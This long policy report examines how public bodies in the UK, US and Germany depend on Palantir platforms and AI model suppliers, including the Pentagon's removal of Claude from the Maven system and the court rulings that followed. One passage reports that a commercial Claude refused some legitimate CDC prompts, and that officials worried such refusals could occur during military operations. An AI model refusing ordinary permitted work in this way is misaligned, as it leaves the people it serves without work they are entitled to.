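A contract that ends by default only helps if a replacement is ready, and finding one takes far longer than three months, which is only enough time to tell the current supplier that it has lost the work. Bhayat said that the last purchase took more than 15 months, and the government expects the next to take 18. To have a new supplier under contract by March 2027, the NHS would have had to start an 18-month tender in September 2025. If it also wanted a year to move hospitals across, it would have had to start in September 2024, six months after the contract began.

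The health committee could not get a clear answer about what leaving would involve. Coleman asked Bhayat several times whether a new supplier could be in place by March, and Bhayat replied that commercial teams were still working on it. Gill said work was being done to prepare for a possible exit, but Bhayat then said this was the ordinary contract review. Thompson argued that the NHS could assess the risks of moving only after it had decided to leave and chosen a new supplier. He is right that a detailed migration plan has to wait until then. But if ministers will not leave until they know how disruptive it would be, and cannot know that until they have decided to leave, they will always stay. The NHS could avoid this by listing what the platform does in each hospital and estimating what it would take to rebuild, which does not require knowing who will win the tender.

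The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had asked for something like this two weeks earlier. In *Rewiring the state* (2026), its MPs found that the public sector depends on a few large technology companies and that the government seems "worryingly comfortable" with this. They called Palantir's growing presence an "unacceptable point of weakness", as quoted in Good Law Project's *MPs call for government to kick Palantir out of the NHS*. They wanted ministers to use the 2027 exit and publish a fully costed exit plan by the end of 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *SIT Committee urges Palantir exit in push to end US cloud grip*. The NHS would then build its own replacement or find a British supplier, as Nation.Cymru's *MPs warn Palantir’s role in public services is ‘unacceptable point of weakness’* reported.

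The exit plan was the more practical of these demands. The committee reported only nine months before March 2027. Two weeks later, Shadbolt told the health committee that a fully British system would be "a stretch". He thought the country had the talent, but companies would need time to form a consortium. Hennessy was more hopeful about March, if the NHS asked for common standards and separate components instead of another all-in-one product.

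Meanwhile the health service was still telling hospitals to join. In April 2026 a minister's written answer, the Department of Health and Social Care's *NHS* (2026), restated the expectation that all providers and care boards would be using the platform's core products by 2028/29. Officials later said that this was not compulsory and that hospitals with better tools could keep them. By the end of March, 117 of the 134 acute hospital trusts were using the platform, against a contractual target of 100. This was a success for the programme, but it also meant that more hospitals would have to move if the health service changed supplier.

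### The decision of November 2026

Before deciding, ministers heard from Nicola Byrne, the National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of patient data. In June she had asked NHS England why supplier staff could see identifiable records, which she had not known they could do, according to Digital Health's *Data guardian seeks clarification on Palantir patient data access* (2026). Gill told MPs that an official privacy assessment had wrongly mentioned only NHS staff, but that the access itself had not changed and was time-limited and open to audit.

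Byrne gave her formal advice in October. According to the National Data Guardian's *NDG advises minister on public and professional trust in the FDP* (2026), she asked the government to give trust substantial weight when it chooses suppliers, to base decisions on clear evidence of benefits and limitations, and to consider open standards and open-source technology as ways to address lock-in. She recommended neither keeping nor dropping Palantir.

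Her first point goes further than Gill was willing to go. Gill had told the health committee that the NHS could not run procurement on political preference. But mistrust can have practical effects on a data system. According to a report cited by an MP on the committee, officials had warned the previous health secretary that Palantir's public profile would make it harder to expand the platform and include family doctors' records. The contract does forbid Palantir from embarrassing the NHS in ways likely to reduce public trust, but this covers only acts connected with the agreement. That would seem to exclude the company's work for immigration enforcement and armed forces, which many objectors cite.

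On 16 November the health minister James Frith told MPs that Palantir's contract for the NHS data platform would run until March 2029. Formal procurement of its successor will begin in the second half of 2027 and take about 18 months, according to *UK to end Palantir's NHS data platform contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026). The tender will favour open standards and leave more room for British technology. Foreign companies may bid, but Frith did not say whether Palantir could. The government extended the contract for continuity of care, according to EveryDoctor's *Palantir and the NHS*.

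The *Financial Times* had reported earlier that month that a review found it impractical to replace Palantir within four months. Foxglove called this nonsense. In *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir’s NHS contract*, Hegarty (2026) cites an exit schedule that he says obliges Palantir to provide support for up to 24 months after the contract ends. If he is right, ministers could have let the contract lapse in March 2027 without a replacement ready and used the support period to put one in place by March 2029, the same date the extension gives them.

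Letting the contract lapse would have committed the government to leaving, and Palantir would have spent two years supporting a system it was about to lose. Under the extension, Palantir has a strong incentive to make the platform as useful as it can before the next competition. According to Hegarty, its chief lobbyist emailed MPs on the day of the announcement to say how the company would use the time to improve its position for future contracts. A more useful platform could help hospitals in the short run, but it will also make Palantir harder to beat.

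The timetable is a bigger problem than the extension. If the 18-month tender starts in July 2027, it will finish around January 2029, leaving two or three months to move well over a hundred hospitals before the contract ends in March. If it starts in October, it will finish after the contract has ended. Starting in December 2026 would have meant finishing in June 2028, with about nine months left. NHS England presumably needs some time to decide what to ask for, and a badly written tender could repeat the problems of the first. But on the announced dates, hospitals will almost certainly still be using Palantir's software after March 2029, either during the support period or under one of the two further one-year extensions in the original contract.

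According to *Palantir* (2026), a statement by the Doctors' Association UK, a coalition of campaigners has asked for an exit plan before the government selects a new supplier, and for hospitals to stop expanding their use of the platform. The exit plan would help the NHS negotiate on price even if Palantir won again. A freeze on expansion is harder to justify for a hospital that still works from paper and has no other tool.

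### How American hospital reporting returned to the CDC

In under three years, the US government twice changed who collected its hospital data. Before the pandemic, hospitals reported infections to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, through its National Healthcare Safety Network. In July 2020 the CDC's parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), gave hospitals a few days to stop sending the CDC their daily covid-19 figures and report instead through their states or a portal run by a company called TeleTracking. The figures then went into HHS Protect, a new data platform the department had built with Palantir's Foundry.

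The administration argued that the CDC's system was too slow for decisions such as where to send scarce drugs. Many public health experts feared that political appointees would gain control of the numbers. The CDC could still see the data in HHS Protect but no longer managed their collection.

Hospital reporting returned to the CDC's network in December 2022, 29 months after it had left, ending TeleTracking's role as the collector. CDC staff, who set the definitions and know the usual patterns, could again ask hospitals directly about figures that looked wrong.

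Palantir stayed on under a five-year contract worth up to $443 million, which the CDC awarded in the same month. The contract brought HHS Protect and several other Palantir-based systems together in one platform for tracking disease. The government had replaced the system that gathered the data but kept the supplier of the system that combined it. Returning the work to the CDC restored the agency's authority over the figures, but the CDC would still have to find a replacement for Palantir if it ever wanted to leave.

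## What did it take to remove one AI model from the Pentagon's Maven system?

The CDC took back its hospital figures but stayed on Palantir's platform. In 2026 the Pentagon also kept a Palantir platform, the Maven Smart System, while removing one of the AI models that ran on it, Claude, made by the American company Anthropic. The order allowed 180 days for the removal. Most of Maven stayed in place, so the case shows what it takes to replace a single layer of a system.

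### From drone video to 100,000 users

Project Maven began in 2017 as an attempt to make software recognise objects, such as vehicles, in drone video. Google worked on it at first, but after thousands of employees protested, the company announced in 2018 that it would not renew its contract. The Pentagon found other suppliers and, with Palantir, made the project much broader.

*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) describes a tool that brings together separate systems, data streams and intelligence for commanders, and greatly speeds up targeting. For example, the software might detect a vehicle in a satellite image. An analyst could then compare it with other intelligence on the area and send it to a commander as a possible target, all in one program.

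James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defense, said on 22 September 2026 that Maven had grown from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000. He linked the growth to Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Those figures show how fast the military can work with Maven, but not how many targets were correctly chosen.

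*Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven had also replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems that the military used to analyse data. In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, ordered officials to make Maven a programme of record by the end of the fiscal year, which would give it a settled place in the defence budget. The Pentagon had already raised the contract's ceiling to more than $1 billion.

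### What Claude did in Maven

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Until early 2026 it was the only large language model publicly known to run on the Pentagon's classified networks.

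In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, said Claude worked more like a chatbot than an independent agent. It sat on top of existing software, turned large amounts of text into readable summaries, and had no connection to weapons.

In a typical arrangement of this kind, the platform finds the records a user has permission to see, adds an instruction, sends both to the model and displays the answer. Because the platform handles the data and permissions, another model that reads and writes text can replace the first. A source close to Palantir, whom the magazine did not name, said it was simple to replace one model with another.

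The model was hard to remove because of what people had built around it. Two unnamed people told Reuters that Maven used many prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and one of them said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software (*Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*). A workflow is a series of automated steps, and one step may rely on how a particular model tends to answer. Suppose a prompt asks for map coordinates, one per line, and the next step plots them. If the new model adds an introduction before the coordinates, the plotting may fail until an engineer rewrites the prompt.

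### The dispute over permitted uses

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always barred two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a person deciding. In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a chatbot platform for military staff. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept these two.

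The Pentagon said it did not intend to use AI in either way, as Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026) reported. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said law and policy already ruled both out. He objected to a company having a say in the matter. He wrote that the military would obey the law but would not "bend to whims of any one for-profit tech company", as quoted in Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026).

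An anonymous senior official also raised a practical objection in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), arguing that the two categories had large grey areas and that the Pentagon could not negotiate each use separately or risk Claude unexpectedly blocking one. For instance, software that shoots down incoming missiles without waiting for a person is autonomous, but many people would not class it with a drone that hunts for soldiers. Michael also said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception, which an officer under attack may not have time to do.

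Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. The company also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to act lawfully would not offer enough protection. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, and repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier.

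Anthropic's case on weapons rests partly on knowledge of its own product. A company that rates its crane for ten tonnes also restricts how customers may lawfully use it, and few would object, because the manufacturer knows the crane. Anthropic's case on surveillance relies more on a judgement about rights and the state of the law, and the government can fairly reply that such judgements belong to Congress and the courts. Anthropic can respond that no company has to sell a product for a purpose it thinks wrong, as long as the customer is free to buy elsewhere.

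The Pentagon was not quite free to do that yet. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, but he also gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a risk to the military's supply chain, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Threatening to use that law makes sense only if the government badly needs the product.

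Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. He threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March. Two days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days.

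### Rebuilding, approving and relearning

The military could not drop Claude at once because it was using it in a war. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that Stanley said in mid-March it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products then in use in operations in Iran. So for a while American forces kept using a product that the Pentagon had just called a threat to national security.

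Any replacement needed approval to run on classified networks. Kahn said changing software inside the Pentagon can be "excruciating", and that even installing Microsoft Office takes months. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months. OpenAI had a head start because, within hours of the ban on its rival, it announced a deal to put its models on classified networks.

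Staff also had to learn what mistakes the new models make. People who had used Claude for months knew which prompts it handled badly and which answers needed checking. Kahn, who studies automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, worried that the bias would get worse for a time because users would keep looking for Claude's mistakes while the replacement made different ones. According to Scientific American, the change would be hardest for the heaviest users, who had built the most customised workflows.

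The order also applied to defence contractors, who had to report how far they relied on Anthropic's products and begin phasing them out. Trade associations told the court that their members had no clear guidance on work that Claude had helped produce and that was now part of their own products. A program written with Claude's help keeps running without Claude, so a company could spend a lot on rewriting it and end up with the same program.

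Many of the people who had to make the change disliked it. All of the following accounts come from people who spoke anonymously to Reuters during the phase-out, for the same report in Air Force Times:

- An official said staff had gone back to tools such as Microsoft Excel for some jobs that Claude used to do, such as searching large datasets.
- A contractor called Claude the best model and said Grok, made by xAI, often gave inconsistent answers to the same question.
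- A Pentagon technologist said some staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still building workflows with Claude.
- The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay in the hope of a settlement.

These accounts are good evidence of disruption and reluctance but weaker evidence about which model was better, because people usually prefer a tool they already know. Michael gave the opposite account in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), saying that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either. He had just spent months defending the change, so his opinion is also weak evidence about which model was better, and none of these people offered test results.

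Another official, also anonymous, told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home was as productive as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the government platform, GenAI.mil, which did not let staff build agents or use the AI inside their email. Adding Claude to the platform would not have removed those limits.

### What happened at the deadline

The 180 days ended on 1 September. Nine days later, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the military's classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said all the Maven work had moved "months ago". By his account, the Pentagon missed the deadline in its memo, though perhaps by only a few weeks.

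In October the Pentagon said that its use of Claude had ended. The BBC's sources said Claude was in Maven until shortly before then, which is hard to reconcile with "months ago". Michael had a reason to make the change look easy, and outsiders cannot check what unnamed sources know. Both accounts could be partly true, because so many commands use Maven that some may have changed models long before others.

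Even the later date would mean that Maven changed models in about seven months, well under the 12 to 18 that Saunders had suggested. One likely reason is that he was talking about replacing a whole system, while Maven's platform stayed on the network and officials had to approve a new model within it. The fighting in Iran may also have sped up approvals.

The full cost is unclear. Reuters could not establish how long Palantir's rebuilding would take, and Saunders spoke only of "a substantial cost". A full estimate would include engineers' time, staff hours spent on manual work, and contractors' expenses, some of which they will presumably pass on to the Pentagon in later prices.

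### Two rulings on two designations

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco considered the designation under section 3252 of title 10, which covers the Pentagon's national security systems. The other designation was under section 4713 of title 41, part of a 2018 law on federal purchasing. Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*, explains that a company can challenge a designation under the 2018 law in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

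| | Judge Lin, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| Result | Struck the designation down | Upheld the designation, 2–1 |
| Did the government retaliate for Anthropic's speech? | Yes | No |
| Other orders at issue | Blocked the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic | None |
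| Effect on the Pentagon | It may still choose another supplier | It may keep Claude out of defence contracts |

Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin read this as covering covert acts, and found that openly insisting on contract terms did not qualify. She also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. It had not explained why milder measures would fail, and the risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic, instead of from the under secretary for intelligence. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

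The government's reasons had also changed during the case. Michael first told the court that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. By the end, the government argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version. The government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its criticism and had violated its rights to free speech and due process.

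Her ruling was a partial victory for Anthropic. She rejected its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she entered judgment for several agencies that had taken no relevant action. She also did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude.

The D.C. Circuit's majority, by contrast, found it reasonable to designate a supplier that had refused two military uses, and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth had raised the "deeply sobering prospect" of constrained models shutting down unexpectedly and causing operations to fail.

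The dissenter was almost certainly Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson. She heard the case in May with Katsas and Neomi Rao, according to the legal blog Notice & Comment. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Henderson sharply criticised Hegseth's decision at that hearing, while Katsas and Rao stressed how unpredictable such models are and doubted that the court could second-guess him.

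Both rulings can stand because each court reviewed a different designation. The government itself argued this in early September, after its loss before Lin, when it told the D.C. Circuit that the two designations were "distinct agency actions", as quoted in MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). In practice, civilian agencies may buy from Anthropic again, and a defence contractor may use Claude in unrelated business, but the Pentagon can exclude Claude from military work.

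The courts' reasoning is harder to reconcile, because Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, and the appeals court, judging the same few weeks of events, found that it had not. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to different threats. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider in October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought in late November that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

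The rulings had little effect on whether Claude left Maven. Lin suspended the section 3252 designation in March but let the Pentagon change suppliers, and in April the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the other designation. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon could also have dropped Claude through ordinary purchasing rules. The government replied that those rules would not deal properly with Anthropic as a subcontractor. This is a real problem in Maven, because the military got Claude through Palantir, but Lin noted that Michael's original memo had not mentioned the problem.

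### How a supplier's limits create dependence

A government that rents a model also depends on what its maker will allow. How much this matters depends on whether the limit is in the contract, the model's behaviour or the terms for the next version.

Anthropic's two limits were in the contract. The company could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not change or switch off a model once the model was running on military systems. If an officer had used Claude for a forbidden purpose, Anthropic might never have known. If it had found out, it could have sued or refused future business, but it could not have stopped the operation.

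A limit that a model learns in training is different because it works without anyone at the company having to act. In 2025 the CDC used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this, and Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. Still, the refusals show that Katsas's worry has some basis, because a refusal that merely annoys a disease researcher could be dangerous during a battle.

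Testing reduces this risk. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies already tested each new Claude model on realistic prompts before approving it. They could also run thousands of examples from real operations and count the refusals, although they might still miss a rare one. Tests of any replacement model could miss rare refusals too, so changing supplier does not remove the problem.

The Pentagon is probably most vulnerable when it needs new versions of a model. It could have kept its existing copy of Claude, but rival models would soon have surpassed that copy. Michael said the leading company changes every month, perhaps every week. A supplier that cannot interfere with an installed model can still withhold a better one or attach new conditions to it. The government's lawyer warned the D.C. Circuit of a "very real prospect of new red lines", as reported in Axios' *Government doubles down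 on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

In a January memo, Hegseth required an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. The clause addresses contractual limits but does not stop a model from refusing requests. Michael's solution was to use several suppliers. He said relying on a single model was a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute, because the company that made it might also have fallen behind its competitors. Having several models protects the Pentagon against both problems, as long as their makers do not all set the same limits.

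Other suppliers may set similar limits. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in February that he shared Anthropic's two limits. His company first accepted the Pentagon's terms, then added safeguards on surveillance after a backlash, according to Scientific American. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater". If he was right, the Pentagon got fewer restrictions by switching; otherwise, it went through months of disruption to end up with a supplier that objects to some of the same uses.

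### A new model on a more entrenched platform

While the Pentagon was removing Claude from Maven, it was also making Maven harder to remove. In March, the same month as the order to remove Claude, Feinberg ordered that Maven be given a permanent place in the budget. By the time the Pentagon declared the removal finished, Maven had about twice as many users as in January and was doing the work of several older systems.

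The platform probably made it easier to change models. Palantir could connect a new model to the same data and permissions, and fix the workflows that depended on the old one. If ten separate systems had each used Claude, the Pentagon might have had to organise ten sets of engineers and obtain ten approvals. But the same arrangement would make Palantir much harder to replace. A new supplier would have to rebuild the data connections, permissions and workflows for more than 100,000 people, and some of the systems they used before Maven may no longer be running.

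Palantir is unlikely to fall out with the military over permitted uses. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, warned in March that if technology companies "screw the military", the government could nationalise their technology. But a customer may need to leave for other reasons, such as a steep price rise, a serious security failure or a better rival.

The Pentagon has begun to reduce its dependence on suppliers for models and data centres. It buys from several model companies and wants Congress to fund data centres that the government would own and contractors would run. Michael's argument against relying on one model, that the supplier might stop being the best, also applies to Maven, but the Pentagon has been closing down alternatives to that platform instead of adding them.

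## What do police contracts and court rulings show?

In 2017 the New York Police Department (NYPD) replaced a Palantir platform altogether, which the Pentagon has not tried to do with Maven. Outside bodies have limited other police forces' use of such software. Germany's constitutional court ruled on when officers may use it, and in 2026 the London mayor's policing office refused to approve a contract for it.

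### Who could keep the NYPD's analysis

BuzzFeed News reported in June 2017 that the NYPD was cancelling its Palantir contract. The department had started work on a replacement the previous summer and planned to switch by early July. The new system, Cobalt, combined IBM products with software the department wrote itself. According to the report, the police thought it would be cheaper and easier to use, and liked having more control over it.

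The department still had the records it had put into the software, so the dispute was about the analysis. If a detective had used Palantir to connect a phone found at one shooting, a car seen at another, and a man linked to both, those connections and the detective's reasons for making them might exist only in Palantir's software.

The NYPD wanted this work in a standard format that Cobalt could read. BuzzFeed's unnamed sources said Palantir had not provided it that way and was worried about exposing its intellectual property. The department had a reasonable claim to the work because it had paid for the detectives' hours. Palantir's concern was also reasonable, because a file of connections is of little use without a key explaining what each type of connection means, and such a key might show a competitor how the software organises its data.

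It is unclear how the dispute ended. The department could leave anyway because it had built a replacement before cancelling, which the NHS had not done when its own contract came up for renewal. Many of the saved connections concerned closed cases, which probably also helped. A better contract would have specified the export format and required a trial export every year, while the supplier still wanted to keep the customer.

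### One search across German police databases

Police in the German state of Hesse have used Palantir's software since 2017, under the name hessenDATA. North Rhine-Westphalia has a similar system called DAR, and Bavaria has one called VeRA. All three let an officer search several police databases at once.

Bavaria has connected its case-handling systems, its database for police searches and the messages forces send each other. It has also added some fields from the systems for dispatching patrols and processing traffic offences, according to heise online's *Federal Council calls for rapid deployment for the police*. Some of these records concern people who are not suspected of anything, such as witnesses or people who called for help.

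State governments argued in court that investigators of terrorism and organised crime now face so much data, in so many formats, that ordinary searches are too slow. The judges largely accepted this and found that automated analysis could produce leads that less intrusive methods could not produce as effectively.

They still ruled against Hesse and Hamburg on 16 February 2023, in a case brought by GFF, a civil liberties group, and its partners. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023) explains that such analysis interferes with the rights of everyone whose data the police process, for two reasons:

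- **Reuse.** Police may have collected a record for one purpose and now want it for another. In general they may reuse it only if the new purpose is important enough to have justified collecting it in the first place.
- **New knowledge.** Joined records can reveal things that no single record contains, and can come close to a full profile of a person.

The court therefore ruled that the more the software can reveal, the stronger the grounds police need to use it. Its central test is whether there is an "identifiable danger", which roughly means that facts point towards a particular harm rather than a general likelihood of crime.

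| What the law lets the software do | What police may use it to protect | Grounds they need |
|---|---|---|
| Serious intrusion, for example analysing unlimited data by any method | Particularly weighty interests, such as life, limb or liberty | A sufficiently identifiable danger |
| A less serious intrusion | Interests of considerable weight, for example by preventing fairly serious crimes | An identifiable danger |
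| A less serious intrusion | Particularly weighty interests | Possibly something short of an identifiable danger |
| Nothing more revealing than officers could find by hand, only faster | The purposes for which police may already use the data | The ordinary rules on reuse may be enough |

Both state laws allowed the most serious kind of intrusion without requiring an identifiable danger. They put almost no limits on the data or the methods. As written, they would have allowed self-learning systems and predictions of how dangerous a person might be.

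Hesse's police described a narrower practice, in which every analysis started from an actual or suspected crime. But the court judged the laws by what they allowed, even where the technology did not exist yet. This makes sense for software that a company keeps updating, because the police may later get a feature that nobody foresaw when parliament passed the law.

### What changed after the judgment

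The court struck down Hamburg's rule immediately, but police there had never used it. It let Hesse keep using hessenDATA until 30 September 2023 at the latest, while the state government wrote a new law. Until then, officers could use it only if they suspected that somebody had committed a particularly serious crime and expected similar crimes that would endanger lives or the security of the state. They also had to explain each use in writing, and could not include data from bugged homes, phone taps or undercover officers.

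Hesse changed its law that summer and kept the software. Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023) reported that Bavaria's interior minister, Joachim Herrmann, promised on the day of the judgment to write a legal basis for VeRA. His ministry later told the Bayerischer Landtag, the state parliament, that it had begun testing the system with real data in March 2023. The tests may have been lawful under older rules, but the new law came only in 2024, more than a year after real people's records first went into the system. GFF also filed complaints against the police laws of North Rhine-Westphalia in 2022 and Bavaria in 2025.

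The judgment did not require any state to change supplier, and use of Palantir's software has since spread. Bavaria had chosen the company in March 2022 after a Europe-wide tender in which no other bidder met the state's criteria, according to the Bayerische Staatsregierung's *Herrmann* (2022). The contract lets the federal government and every other state's police buy on the same terms, the ministry told the Bayerischer Landtag.

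Baden-Württemberg used that clause. According to an official answer published by its parliament, the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, the state needed no tender of its own and no individual negotiations. This saved months of work but left companies whose products had improved since 2022 with no chance to bid.

According to the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, the German state's parliament, its members asked why ministers thought an alternative would cause delay and how much the state would have paid by the time its police could use the software. The state had signed the contract before it had a law that allowed such analysis. Parliament passed one in November 2025.

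In 2023, by contrast, the federal interior minister stopped plans for a national version of VeRA. BDK, a union of German detectives, objected that her own ministry had pushed the tender forward and already spent part of the money set aside for it. The union's chairman, Dirk Peglow, told a parliamentary committee in April 2024 that the decision would considerably weaken the police's ability to analyse data.

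In 2025 the Federal Council, the chamber that represents the states, called for rapid deployment of an analysis platform. Herrmann has said that Bavaria does not want to wait years for the technology, although it still aims to have software developed in Europe. Each state that joins the Bavarian contract is one fewer potential customer for a European company.

### What a source-code review can show

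Bavaria had promised to have an independent German institute check Palantir's code before the police used it. The Fraunhofer Institute for Secure Information Technology examined the software and its source code, the instructions that programmers write. The main worry was that the software might contain a hidden way for data to leave police systems.

In March 2023 Bavaria's criminal police office announced that there were no data protection concerns and that the review had found no way for data to leave the system improperly by bypassing access restrictions, according to BDK. Herrmann later made a stronger claim in a press release from the Bayerische Staatsregierung, the state government, saying the institute had demonstrated that the software fully protected security and data. The police office's wording is safer because failing to find a back door in a large program gives reviewers good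 reason for confidence but doesn't prove that none exists.

The review was still worth doing. Few customers get to see a supplier's code, and a company that meant to copy police data would take a big risk by letting experts read it. But the review's findings apply to only one version of the program.

Members of parliament raised this problem in 2022. They asked how the government would make sure that the program running on police computers matched the code the institute had read, and whether an institute would check the code again after each update, as the Bayerischer Landtag records. Reviewers can check for a match by building the program from the code themselves and comparing it with the installed one. Checking updates is harder, because a supplier may send them often and a full review takes months. A faster option would be to review only the changed lines and to block the system from contacting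 any outside computer in the meantime.

A clean review is also weak evidence that the system gives the right answers. Bavaria connected real data only after the review ended, so the institute could not have seen how the software handled police records. If two men share a name and a birthday, even secure software may merge them into one suspect. Measuring how often this happens would require a test on known cases, broadly similar to some American cities' audits of gunshot detectors. A code review would also not show whether an officer had a lawful reason to search, or how easily Bavaria could move to another supplier.

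### How City Hall blocked London's £50 million contract

The Metropolitan Police first tried Palantir on its own staff. The force had promised to look for patterns of bad behaviour among officers after a BBC documentary in October 2025, and it had failed several times to combine its workforce data. A three-month pilot did this, and the force then extended the pilot for another three months.

The pilot cost £489,999, according to Good Law Project. That was £10,001 below the £500,000 limit above which the Met needs approval from the Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime (MOPAC), which oversees the force and is legally the buyer in its contracts.

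The force then planned a much larger system, Unified Operational Analytics, which would also automate work on criminal intelligence. This time the Met needed approval. Elgueta reported in *Met Police Palantir contract blocked by City Hall* that the system would have cost £25.3 million in 2026–27, with an optional second year for £24.8 million.

On 21 May 2026 the deputy mayor for policing, Kaya Comer-Schwartz, refused, writing that the Met had not ensured or demonstrated value for money. The London Assembly's *Questions over “clear and serious breach” of procurement rules* (2026) reports that MOPAC also found a "clear and serious breach" of those rules, because the Met had seriously considered only one supplier.

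The Met's deputy commissioner, Matt Jukes, rejected this in a public letter. Jukes (2026) says in *Unified Operational Analytics Procurement* that the force searched a government list of approved suppliers without favouring anyone, and that only one product met its needs. In his view, the breach was a disagreement about MOPAC's internal approval rules, and nobody had broken the law.

His own timeline helps explain the disagreement. On 31 March the Met's executive committee endorsed the approach. A MOPAC representative attended and did not object to seeking approval in parallel. By 10 April the force had picked its supplier and the committee had conditionally approved the contract. MOPAC later sent 49 questions, which the Met answered in 16 pages. The force consulted MOPAC at length, but mostly after it had chosen Palantir, when MOPAC could do little except accept or refuse the choice.

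Jukes noted that MOPAC did not mention data protection, foreign control or lock-in when it refused the contract, and presumed that the Met had reassured City Hall about them. If so, MOPAC blocked the contract only because of how the Met bought the system.

### What the police expected to gain

The Met's case for the system was largely about time and money:

- Searching about 50 reports for about 50 names takes ten people around eight hours. One person could do it in an hour.
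- Analysing a seized phone could take two hours instead of 48, which would help clear a backlog in cases of violence against women and girls.
- Other forces' experience suggested a saving of about 1,000 hours in each advanced operation.

The first figure would mean one hour of work instead of 80. Much of the saving comes from having the software rank the intelligence by risk, so that nobody has to search all of it by hand. That is a gain if the ranking is good, but if the software puts an important report near the bottom, the one remaining person may never open it. The letter gives no error rate for the ranking.

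The Met forecast savings of £27.3 million in the first year and £48.2 million in the optional second year. After subtracting the contract price, it would gain about £2 million in the first year and £23 million in the second. The Met had chosen a short contract so that it could test the market again and avoid lock-in, but leaving after the first year would have meant giving up almost all the forecast gain. A delay of a few weeks in that year could have turned the £2 million gain into a loss.

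Jukes wrote that the pilot uncovered serious corruption, undeclared relationships and 7,000 anomalies that "may indicate error or manipulation". Police Professional's *MOPAC grants MPS a 12-month extension to Palantir pilot* (2026) reports that the force's professional standards department was pursuing a number of cases. These are serious results for a force with a history of misconduct. But some of the 7,000 anomalies may be typing mistakes, and it would help to know how many.

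The people whose data was used also had reasons to object. Computer Weekly's *Met Palantir pilot* (2026) found gaps in the force's data protection assessment concerning surveillance, transparency and consultation with staff. An officer wrongly marked as suspicious could face an investigation because of a pattern nobody had explained to them.

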